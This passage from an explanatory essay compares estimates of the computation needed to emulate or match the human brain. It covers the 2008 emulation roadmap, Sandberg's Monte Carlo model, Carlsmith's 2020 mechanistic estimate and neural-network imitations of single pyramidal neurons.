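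Simulating single molecules requires shorter time steps, of 10^-15 seconds, because the atoms in a molecule vibrate that quickly. The shorter steps alone account for nine of the thirteen powers of ten in computation between levels 9 and 10. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such simulations usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of real time, and a few microseconds at most. But the processes in an ion channel often take milliseconds or longer.

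Slow processes don't need short time steps, however. Gene expression takes minutes to hours, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a model could update it less often. Yet their proteome estimate assumes that all 10^19 concentrations are recalculated 10,000 times a second. Updating them once a second would take 10^22 FLOP/s instead of 10^26, plus whatever the electrical model needs. Some chemical processes in neurons take less than a millisecond, so the right figure for a careful program probably lies between the two. The roadmap's totals for the chemical levels are best read as enough computation for a program that updates everything at the same rate.

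The number of entities depends on how finely the model divides the brain into compartments. A common rule is to make compartments short enough that the voltage differs by only about 5% from one to the next. Along an unbranched stretch of dendrite, this allows compartments 100 to 200 micrometres long, but dense branching requires lengths of 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about one compartment per synapse, or 10^15 in total, so moving from spiking networks to electrophysiology adds no entities. The extra computation comes from more arithmetic for each entity and shorter time steps.

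The metabolome row raises the number of compartments to 10^16, which the table doesn't explain. It assumes 100 chemicals in each compartment, and the proteome row assumes 1,000. Both chemical counts are round guesses. Researchers had identified about 200 chemicals that take part in synaptic plasticity, while a database of human synapse proteins listed about 3,000, many of which may have nothing to do with signalling. Level 8 allows ten states for each protein. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the number of states could be far larger, because a cell can modify one protein in several ways at once. If too many of the combinations matter, the model has to store each protein molecule separately.

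The 2008 roadmap also considers dividing the brain into small cubes, in case chemicals or electric fields in the space between cells matter. It gives a count of 1.4 × 10^18 for cubes 10 micrometres wide. But the brain's volume is about 1.4 litres, which makes 1.4 × 10^12 such cubes, a million times fewer. The corrected count is well below the number of compartments, so such a coarse grid might add little computation to a level 5 model.

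### The workshop poll

Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at the Oxford workshop which level a whole brain emulation would need. The consensus "appeared to be" levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about less detailed models. Another two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala wanted at least level 4 to emulate an individual, and expected to need level 6 or deeper to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and random synaptic release contribute to the brain's computation.

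The roadmap's acknowledgements list thirteen participants. Fiala, Koene and Kenneth Hayworth worked in neuroscience, and Bruce McCormick developed machines for scanning brain tissue. Merkle and Freitas, who had made some of the early estimates, also took part, as did the economist Robin Hanson and the philosophers Toby Ord, Nick Shackel and Rebecca Roache.

This is a small and unusual group, and four dissenters are a large share of it. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended. People who accept an invitation to plan brain emulation presumably tend to think it can be done, which is easier to believe if the necessary level isn't too deep. The poll was also informal, and the roadmap doesn't report how many attendees chose each level. The poll was about emulating a brain like Ruth's, so it offers little guidance on how much computation a machine needs to do the brain's tasks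 in some other way.

Even taken at face value, the answer leaves a ten-millionfold range, since levels 4 to 6 run from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s in the roadmap's table.

### Treating the level as a random variable

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used the poll differently. A Monte Carlo model repeatedly draws each uncertain quantity at random and calculates the result, so that the spread of results reflects the uncertainty. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios.

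Each scenario starts by drawing the level at which scale separation occurs. The draws follow a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a variance of one level, so about two-thirds of them fall within one level of the centre. This is close to the range that the workshop favoured. The program then uses the roadmap's figures to convert the level into a computing requirement, so any error in those figures carries through to the results. The levels are also unevenly spaced. By the printed figures, level 4 requires 10,000 times less computation than level 5, and level 6 requires 1,000 times more than level 5.

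The program then draws a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, and a future curve for computing power per dollar. The curve eventually flattens, as physical limits suggest it must. Serious work on scanning begins at a random time within thirty years and takes about ten years, give or take ten. The time needed to learn how to turn scans into working models varies even more. Emulation arrives when the computers, the scans and the neuroscience are all ready.

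In the scenarios where brain emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, half the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4% fall before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never become powerful enough. Most of the successful emulations use far more energy than a biological brain, and some need more electricity than the whole world produces.

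Sandberg writes that using other data and other curves doesn't change the conclusions drastically, but some of the numbers change a lot. With a different set of historical prices, the share of scenarios in which hardware never suffices rises from 20% to 51%. With a plain exponential curve, the median date moves to 2115. There is also a problem with the units in Sandberg's conclusion that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, "roughly proteome level". MIPS are millions of instructions per second, so this is 10^33 instructions per second, while the roadmap gives 10^26 FLOP/s for the proteome.

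Letting the level vary is more honest than picking one row of the table, and it shows the effect of each assumption. But it adds no evidence about which level is right. Sandberg says the results largely combine his own guesses, and the guess about the level comes from the poll.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, recalls using a range of 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP/s in an earlier post "just to be on the safe side". These are the roadmap's totals for electrophysiology and the metabolome. The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the brain's abilities require so much computation. Graphics processors running at around 10^11 FLOP/s could already transcribe speech fairly well. If the brain needed 10^22 FLOP/s, this would be a hundred-billionth of its computation, and Sandberg thinks speech must take a larger share than that. The argument counts against needing 10^22 FLOP/s to match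 the brain's abilities, but not against needing it to emulate a brain, because a speech recogniser doesn't have to reproduce ion channels.

### What a million dollars buys

Sandberg and Bostrom also worked out the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough hardware for each level. They used two trends for processing, with computation per dollar growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. Memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years.

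| Level | Memory | Processing, ordinary computers | Processing, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | 2008 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking network | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 2043 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10. Single molecules | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 |

These dates are for hardware only and assume the trends continue unchanged. With $1 billion, the processing dates come about 19 years earlier on the slower trend and 11 years earlier on the faster one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded from these dates that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if simulating the brain at the level of electrophysiology is detailed enough.

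The roadmap's supercomputer dates are calculated as if Roadrunner, which passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, had cost $1 million. It actually cost about $100 million. The price formula in the roadmap's appendix avoids this error and moves the date for 10^18 FLOP/s from 2019 to 2026.

The roadmap's trends can be checked against real machines in 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of a typical leading supercomputer at $600 million and the speed of El Capitan, an American machine, at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which works out at about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s per million dollars. At the same price, LineShine would provide a little under 4 × 10^15. Extended to 2026, the roadmap's supercomputer dates imply about 7 × 10^19, which is more than 10,000 times too high. With the price corrected, the same trend gives about 7 × 10^17, still some 200 times too high. The trend for ordinary computers gives 2.3 × 10^15,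 which is very close to the actual figures.

A million dollars therefore buys enough arithmetic for the population model, as predicted from the slower trend. The spiking network needs about 300 times as much as a million dollars buys, or 3,000 times as much if its row should read 10^19.

Chips built for AI narrow the gap if the model can work with less precise numbers. In 2020, Carlsmith found that about $10,000 bought a processor capable of 10^14 FLOP/s, so $1 million would have bought 10^16. Fugaku, then a leading supercomputer, provided only 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per million dollars of its budget, which also covered developing the technology. Suppose that in 2026 an NVIDIA Rubin processor costs $50,000, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Then $1 million would buy twenty, which together would provide 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers or 3.5 × 10^17 with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit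 figure is within a factor of three of the printed figure for the spiking row.

Those twenty processors would have under 6 terabytes of memory between them, but the roadmap's spiking model needs 8,000. Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to become affordable well before processing, so Sandberg left it out of the Monte Carlo model. Instead, sufficient processing arrived before sufficient memory. El Capitan is fast enough for the 10^18 FLOP/s that the roadmap lists for a spiking model of a human brain, but its 5,400 terabytes of memory are too few to hold one. Zanichelli and colleagues compare it with the Japanese supercomputer Earth Simulator as it stood in 2004. El Capitan is about 42,400 times faster but has only 540 times as much memory.

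## Counting the signals between neurons: the 2020 estimate

The 2008 roadmap picked a level of detail and estimated the computation needed to simulate everything at that level, whereas Carlsmith began with how one cell can affect another. A neuron holds an enormous number of molecules, but they can affect speech or movement only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A program that responds to incoming signals with the same outgoing signals as the neuron could therefore replace it, even if the program left out most of the neuron's chemistry. If programs like this replaced every cell that matters, the whole model should be able to do what the brain does.

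Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method and gives it more weight than the other methods he tried. He first heard the idea that signals between cells are the bottleneck from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The estimate is a sum of three parts:

total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard signalling covers the arrival of spikes at synapses and whatever determines whether a neuron fires. Learning covers changes in how cells respond. The last part covers all other signalling between cells, such as neuromodulators and signals from glia. Carlsmith guesses that it adds little.

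### Is the premise right?

Counterexamples to the premise are hard to find, partly because "signal" can mean any influence of one cell on another. For instance, neurons produce weak electric fields that may affect their neighbours, and Carlsmith classes these as other signalling.

A chemical change inside a cell may have no effect on the spikes the cell sends today but alter how it responds next week. Someone who compared the program with the real neuron for only an hour would find no difference and might wrongly leave the change out. The estimate therefore needs to count the computation for learning separately.

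The premise also doesn't show that the replacement program would need little computation. Several experts Carlsmith consulted thought it would, because a neuron takes in and sends out so little information. But a problem with a short statement and a short answer can still take a lot of computation to solve. Factoring RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took the equivalent of about 900 years on one 2.1 GHz processor core. A neuron's input is larger than that number. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second timed to the nearest millisecond, a neuron takes in 10,000 to 100,000 bits every second.

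Nobody thinks neurons factor large numbers, and Carlsmith suspects the experts' argument is a good one, but he could not find a way to derive a number of FLOPs from it. The premise specifies which behaviour of the cell a program has to match, but estimating how much computation that takes requires other evidence.

### One addition for each arriving spike

The simplest model of a synapse needs one FLOP per spike, to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Units in artificial neural networks pass on graded numbers, so they need a multiplication as well as an addition. But people usually compare those numbers to firing rates, and a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so even this comparison suggests less than two FLOPs per spike.

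With one FLOP per spike, the budget for synapses is:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s

These operations can be low-precision. Bartol and colleagues, whom Carlsmith cites, estimate that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Other estimates range from a fraction of a bit to 5 bits, and some synapses may have only two distinguishable strengths. The neuroscientist Christof Koch suggests 6 to 7 bits for the receiving cell's voltage, because noise hides any change smaller than about a hundredth of the range. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, and AI chips can do 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones.

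Real synapses are more complicated than this in at least two ways. First, they release neurotransmitter at random. If a synapse has ten sacs ready and each has a fixed chance of release, the number released follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. In Open Philanthropy's notes of the discussions, Paul Christiano estimates that drawing such a number for ten sacs at 8-bit precision would take about as much energy as a FLOP. Most network models leave out this randomness. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed neuron models, thought it was an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in some more elaborate way.

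The other complication is that a spike's effect is spread over time. Ion channels on the receiving neuron open and close over some milliseconds, so two spikes that arrive close together have a different effect from two that arrive far apart. The chip designer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per spike to compute this rise and fall over 20 milliseconds. He added one FLOP for the weight and 10 for learning, for a total of about 50. He assumed 2.4 × 10^14 synapses, each receiving five spikes a second, which gives 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. At the firing rates Carlsmith prefers, the same calculation gives between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s.

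Two other experts thought that a model could easily summarise the time course or leave it out. Mathematics supports this view, at least for point neurons, which sum all their inputs in one place. If the effect of each spike decays exponentially, all of a neuron's synapses with the same rate of decay can share one running total. Each arriving spike adds its synapse's weight to the total, and at every time step the program multiplies the total by a constant slightly below one. The decay takes one multiplication per neuron per step for each type of synapse, however many synapses of that type the neuron has. For 10^11 neurons and steps of a millisecond, this comes to 10^14 FLOP/s per type. The shortcut fails if the effect depends on the voltage at the synapse itself, or if inputs interact in the dendrites before they reach the cell body.

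Carlsmith's upper figure for synapses is 100 FLOPs per spike, or up to 10^17 FLOP/s. This covers Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOPs and leaves room for more complicated randomness and for things nobody has thought of. He doesn't give a more exact derivation.

### Deciding when to fire

After the inputs arrive, the simulation must compute whether the neuron fires. Neuroscientists have many models for this, which require vastly different amounts of computation. The table lists four. The FLOP counts for the spiking models come from a 2004 comparison by Eugene Izhikevich.

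| Model | What the computer keeps track of | FLOPs per step | Step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit | The sum of recent inputs | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Integrate-and-fire | A voltage that leaks away and resets after a spike | 5 to 13 | 1 ms | 5 × 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Izhikevich | A voltage and a recovery variable | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | A voltage and the state of the ion channels | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |

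The threshold unit comes from artificial neural networks, where its usual form is called ReLU. It adds its inputs and outputs the sum if positive, or zero otherwise. It has no memory and produces no individual spikes, so its output stands for something like a firing rate.

An integrate-and-fire neuron does have a voltage, which rises with each excitatory input and leaks back towards its resting value in between. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets it. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable, u, which makes the cell harder or easier to excite depending on what it has just done:

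dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, I is the input and time is in milliseconds. When v reaches 30, the program resets v to c and adds d to u. A modeller can make the same two equations behave like many kinds of neuron by changing the four numbers a, b, c and d.

Neither of the last two models says anything about what produces the spike. The Hodgkin–Huxley model does, because it calculates the current through each kind of ion channel:

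C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms after I are the sodium, potassium and leak currents, each with its maximum conductance g and the voltage E at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels have opened, and each has its own equation that depends on the voltage. These equations produce the spike without a reset rule. The single-compartment version uses one voltage for the whole cell, so it needs far less computation than the compartment models in the 2008 roadmap.

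For most of the brain, nobody knows which neuron model is detailed enough. Izhikevich tested whether each model could reproduce the firing patterns of real neurons. The simplest integrate-and-fire model can't slow its firing under a steady input, or delay a spike by an amount that depends on the input's strength. Carlsmith thinks both abilities might well matter. Izhikevich's own model has both and needs about as much computation as the simplest one. He argues that a change of variables turns a class of Hodgkin–Huxley models into his.

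Simple models also predict real spikes fairly well in some conditions. Naud and Gerstner report in a review that such models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and 60% to 100% in one type of inhibitory cell. These experiments used tissue in a dish and injected current straight into the cell body, which bypassed any processing in the dendrites. It is also unclear how accurate the predictions have to be. Carlsmith compares predicting spikes to predicting the volume and pauses of a conversation, which a program might do well without being able to produce a sentence.

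One small circuit allows a better test because its function is known. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that drive the stomach's muscles. Networks of single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons can reproduce those rhythms, but Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that most models fail to reproduce its smooth changes from one mode of operation to another.

Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain's tasks don't require neurons as complex as the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Christiano said he could not think of a function for which the model's extra complexity made it more useful than simpler parts. For firing decisions, Carlsmith uses a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and treats the Izhikevich model's 10^15 as a reasonable default.

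### Paying by the spike or by the clock

Like the formula from Brette and colleagues, Carlsmith's synapse budget charges only when a spike arrives, and a great deal depends on this. With steps of one millisecond, a synapse that receives one spike a second has nothing to do in 999 steps out of 1,000. At 0.1 spikes a second, it is idle in 9,999 steps out of 10,000. A program that does one FLOP at every synapse in every step needs far more computation:

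| What the program charges for | 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second | 10^15 synapses, 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP per arriving spike | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| 1 FLOP per synapse per millisecond | 10^17 | 10^18 |
| 1 FLOP per synapse per 0.1 milliseconds | 10^18 | 10^19 |

The second row is three or four powers of ten higher than the first but includes no more biological detail. The choice between these rows accounts for much of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the roadmap's 10^18 for a spiking network. If each step took 100 FLOPs, his upper figure per spike, the second row would become 10^19 to 10^20.

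Counting computation only when a signal arrives works for exponential decay, but perhaps not for a complex set of interacting chemicals, which the program might have to follow step by step. It also requires suitable hardware. Ordinary AI chips often use as much computation to multiply by zero as by any other number, so they would still do calculations for many silent synapses. Carlsmith regards the hardware limitation as an engineering problem and assumes that it has been solved.

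Unlike synapses, neurons have to be updated regularly, because their voltage can cross the threshold at any moment. Updating 10^11 neurons every millisecond takes 10^14 updates a second, which is in the middle of the range for arriving spikes. The computation for neurons is therefore not negligible, although there are thousands of synapses for every neuron and the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that it would be. A 2009 simulation by IBM researchers updated neurons at regular intervals and synapses only when spikes arrived.

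It may be possible to update neurons less often too. Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then computing all its spikes at once. In a network without loops, that period could be any length. The brain is full of loops, so a neuron's spike can affect its own later input, but the program can safely wait for as long as the signal takes to return. Sarpeshkar's more aggressive estimate counts one millisecond of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, 1,200 FLOPs, each time a neuron fires and nothing in between. At one spike a second, this lowers the estimate for the whole brain from 10^17 to about 10^14 FLOP/s.

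Other evidence suggests that more computation is needed. Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise wrongly unless the time steps are as short as 0.001 milliseconds, at least with standard numerical methods. A thousand times as many steps would raise the computation needed for such neurons to between 5 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. However, Chris Eliasmith's brain models can recognise handwritten digits and continue simple sequences with steps of one millisecond. Cells in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, but such precision may be rare, or may come from combining many less precise inputs.

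### The cost of learning

Everything so far assumes that synaptic weights stay fixed. A model of Ruth tying her shoes might work with fixed weights, but people also learn new tasks, so an estimate of the computation needed for everything a brain can do has to include learning. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method, because nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses.

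The oldest proposals are Hebbian rules, in which a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the recent activity of the two neurons it connects, and sometimes also on a reward signal. Carlsmith estimates that an update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs, based on the version Eliasmith uses in his models.

Artificial networks mostly learn by gradient descent. The program measures the network's error, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to it, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one, so learning roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network with fixed weights. Three of the experts favoured estimates of about this size, although neuroscientists disagree over whether the brain could do anything similar. More sophisticated methods also use the curvature of the error. A full table of curvatures for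 10^14 synapses would have 10^28 entries, and Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses such a method. Simpler methods, which try random changes and keep the ones that bring a reward, take less computation than gradient descent but probably need more experience than people get.

A single number per synapse may not be enough, however. Making a synapse easier to change speeds up learning but also lets new memories overwrite old ones sooner. Benna and Fusi proposed in 2016 that each synapse contains several linked variables, some fast and some slow, so that a memory can form at once and then move into the slower ones. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that simulating this would take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one variable. When Kaplanis and colleagues gave each synapse in an artificial network 30 extra variables, the running time rose by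 a factor of only 1.5 to 2, and the network forgot less.

Carlsmith also argues that slow processes add little to the computation needed. In adult mice, between 3% and 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry most excitatory synapses, appear or disappear over two weeks. If human synapses changed at that rate, there would be between 2 million and 40 million such changes a second across the whole brain, millions of times fewer than the spikes arriving at synapses. Even if simulating each change took a million FLOPs, that would add less than one FLOP per arriving spike.

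This works well for the growth of new connections but less well for changes in strength. Some synapses adjust within a fraction of a second, and others respond to the order of spikes only milliseconds apart. Even if a synapse changes only once an hour, the program may have to update the chemistry that determines whether it changes at every time step.

Carlsmith settles on 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning, and possibly less than 1 if the slow timescales dominate. Several experts found this range reasonable, but Konrad Kording did not, because he thinks the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

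### The total, and what might be wrong with it

| Part of the budget | Low, FLOP/s | High, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| Firing decisions | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| Learning | under 10^13 | 10^17 |

The upper figures add up to 3 × 10^17, but Carlsmith rounds the overall range to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s because he thinks the inputs are too rough to justify keeping the 3. The three ranges don't confirm each other, though they appear to. Carlsmith says he started with one FLOP per spike and then noticed that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover most of the complications he had come across.

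The method could easily give too high a number, as Christiano's test with a computer chip shows. Someone who didn't understand computers might count the 2 × 10^10 transistors in NVIDIA's V100, an AI chip from 2017, allow one FLOP per transistor for each tick of its clock, and conclude that it does 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually does 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Neurons may similarly be the wrong parts to count. Some recordings suggest that about ten variables describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. A model that followed only those variables might need far less than 10^13 FLOP/s. The animals in such experiments usually do very simple tasks, though, so ten variables may be too few to account for the rest of their behaviour. Carlsmith says he would look into this first if he had more time.

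The estimate could also be too low, most obviously if synapses need updating at every time step or if dendrites do a great deal of computing. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, Carlsmith (2020) is more convinced by the arguments that less computation would be enough than by the arguments that more is necessary.

Carlsmith also considers methods based on function, energy and communication. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, though that software could be very difficult to write. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10%.

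An appendix gives probabilities for a narrower question, which later writers rarely mention. Suppose the model must have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each doing roughly the same job as the original. Carlsmith's probabilities for the least computation that such a model needs are:

| FLOP/s needed | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^13 | 15% | 15% |
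| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | 45% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | 75% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | 95% |
| Over 10^21 | 5% | 100% |

By these figures, 10^15 FLOP/s has a 45% chance of being enough for a model built neuron by neuron. The probability in the main conclusion is higher because it allows any method of doing the tasks. Simulating a brain, and not only matching its abilities, would take 10^17 FLOP/s for a 75% chance of success, and even then the simulation might not resemble any particular person.

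### The experts, and what others have made of the estimate

The experts disagreed mainly about where the burden of proof lies. Anthony Zador thought integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate a roundworm, thought very simple models were unlikely to be enough and that, with so much unknown, it was safer to plan for the worst case. Eric Jonas had not heard a convincing argument for any limit on how much information a neuron can store. De Schutter said many common simplifications persist as "the way we do things" and have no solid scientific basis.

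Carlsmith's impression is that a substantial share of computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter, perhaps a majority, would side with the simpler models. This is weak evidence that such models could do what a brain does, because neuroscientists often use them for being easier to run, understand and fit to data. Some of the experts also admitted that opinions on the subject, including their own, come partly from gut feeling, training, or wanting their own research to matter.

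The group was not a representative sample either. Carlsmith chose people for their expertise and willingness to talk, and through professional connections and recommendations from others he had interviewed. He suspects that this favoured people who expect lower requirements. He also notes that he isn't a neuroscientist, didn't check Izhikevich's FLOP counts, and was far from complete in his reading on most of the topics. He listed a proper survey of expert opinion among the projects for others to take up.

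Later work has mostly used the total without these qualifications. In the economic model GATE, for example, a sufficient amount became a minimum. Shiller is more careful about what such a number can be used for. Earlier attempts to estimate how many digital minds there might be, including one by Carlsmith in 2025, counted basic operations. Shiller points out that this avoids deciding where one mind ends and the next begins, but only helps if one knows what a given number of operations amounts to. The estimate also depends on how much of the available hardware is in use.

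The most direct criticism comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who estimate 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s because they think real neurons do far more than the simpler models allow. Their estimate is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's 10^15, but he gave a 20% chance to the range that contains it for a model built neuron by neuron.

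## How much computation one neuron needs

Carlsmith's estimates of the computation needed for firing decisions end with a Hodgkin–Huxley model, which gives the neuron a single voltage and no shape. A real pyramidal cell receives its synapses on branching dendrites, which may transform the signals before they reach the cell body. Carlsmith thinks this dendritic processing is probably the largest uncertainty in the estimates. In 2020, an artificial neural network that imitated a detailed model of one such cell needed about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain if every neuron needed as much. Later models matched the same cell with about two thousand times less computation.

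### What happens on the branches

A point neuron model adds up its inputs as if every synapse sat on the cell body. In a real neuron, dendrites leak current and store charge, so a signal from a distant branch reaches the cell body later, weaker and more spread out in time. Inputs on the same branch also affect each other, because each one changes the local voltage and therefore how much current the next can drive into the cell.

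Dendrites also have voltage-sensitive ion channels, which can produce local spikes. Moore and colleagues, whom Carlsmith cites, recorded from living animals in 2017 and found that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep, and ten times as often while the animals explored. Spikes use a lot of energy, so it would be surprising if dendritic spikes did nothing.

Many excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors, which let much current through only if the membrane around them is already partly excited, so these synapses have more effect when their neighbours are active. The current lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the neighbours don't have to be active at exactly the same moment. If enough neighbouring synapses are active within that time, their currents reinforce each other and set off a local NMDA spike. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) report in *Biophysical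 and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* that a modelled human cell can produce about 25 of these spikes at once in separate parts of its dendrites, compared with 14 in a rat cell.

They also describe a human dendrite that spikes in response to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single unit that adds its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold can't compute this function, called exclusive-or.

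### Cutting a neuron into pieces

Wilfrid Rall, who founded the mathematical study of dendrites, treated them as leaky electrical cables. A compartment model cuts the cable into short pieces and gives each piece i its own voltage:

C_i dV_i/dt = Σ_j g_ij (V_j − V_i) − I_channels,i + I_synapses,i

The sum is the current flowing in from neighbouring pieces, which is proportional to the difference in voltage. The next term is the current leaving through the piece's ion channels, which modellers usually describe with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and the last is the current from its synapses. The computer has to solve these equations together at every time step. More compartments make the model more accurate but slower. In *Multifidelity Simulation-based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators* (2025), which uses steps of 0.025 milliseconds, a layer-5 cell with eight compartments per branch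 takes about four times as long to simulate as a coarser version.

Compartment models can reproduce most of what experimenters have seen dendrites do, but they don't show how much of this detail affects when the cell fires.

### The seven-layer network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to imitate neuron models. Each network received the same incoming spikes as the neuron model and predicted, for every millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell fired. A network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses.

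Their main target was Hay and colleagues' 2011 compartment model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. It has the branching shape of a real cell and 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment. Beniaguev and colleagues put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each dendritic segment, for a total of 1,278 inputs, and sent random spikes to all of them. They also varied the average spike rate at random to cover a wide range of situations.

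They tried many fully connected networks, both deep and wide, but none gave a good match. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to a sliding window of recent input, did give a good match. It needed seven layers with 128 channels each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers and adds that the network also did well on inputs very unlike its training data.

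The network explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell body's voltage. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.9911, which means that, given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, it assigned the higher probability to the one with the spike 99.1% of the time. This score is less impressive than it sounds because spikes are rare. With nearly 1,000 silent milliseconds in every second, a false-alarm rate of only 0.2% adds about two false spikes per second. Some of these may be real spikes that the network placed a millisecond early or late.

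Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA currents and left only AMPA receptors, a faster kind that doesn't depend on the voltage in this way. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units now scored 0.9913 and explained 95.0% of the variance. The cell still had all its branches and other ion channels, so most of the difficulty must have come from the NMDA currents.

However, this change also affected how long the synaptic currents last. In these simulations, AMPA currents decay with a time constant of 3 milliseconds and NMDA currents with one of 70 milliseconds. The larger network may have needed some of its size only to keep track of inputs for longer.

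### From one cell to the whole brain

Carlsmith worked out the computation from the size of the network. It uses 35 time points at each layer, so the multiplications for each millisecond are:

first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

That is roughly 10 million multiplications per millisecond, each with an addition. This makes 2 × 10^7 FLOPs per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Beniaguev told Carlsmith that this estimate for one cell looked about right. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

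ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the Hebrew University brain centre where Beniaguev worked, describes the same result as 600 to 900 artificial neurons for each real one. This number sounds much smaller because it is a count of units, and each unit above the first layer has 4,480 weights.

Carlsmith also guessed, very loosely, that running Hay's detailed model for every neuron in the brain would take 10^24 FLOP/s. He assumed that the compartment model needs about 1,000 times as many FLOPs as the network, because an early version of the study had reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster. A direct count gives a much lower figure. With two synapses per segment, 1,278 inputs imply 639 segments. If each segment takes 500 FLOPs per step, about four times Izhikevich's count for a simpler Hodgkin–Huxley membrane, and there are 40 steps per millisecond, the cell needs about 1.3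 × 10^10 FLOP/s and the brain about 10^21.

By this count, the network does about as much arithmetic as the model it imitates. It probably runs faster because it can do its multiplications in large batches, which suits AI chips, whereas a compartment model must finish each tiny time step before starting the next.

### The same cell with a few thousand parameters

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller network, and released their data so that others could look for one. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) tried a design closer to a real cell in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*.

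A convolutional network has no memory, so it recomputes the cell's state every millisecond from a window of past input. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead stores about 20 numbers that decay at different rates, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates these numbers based on their current values and the recent input. A weighted sum of the stored numbers then gives the voltage and the probability of a spike.

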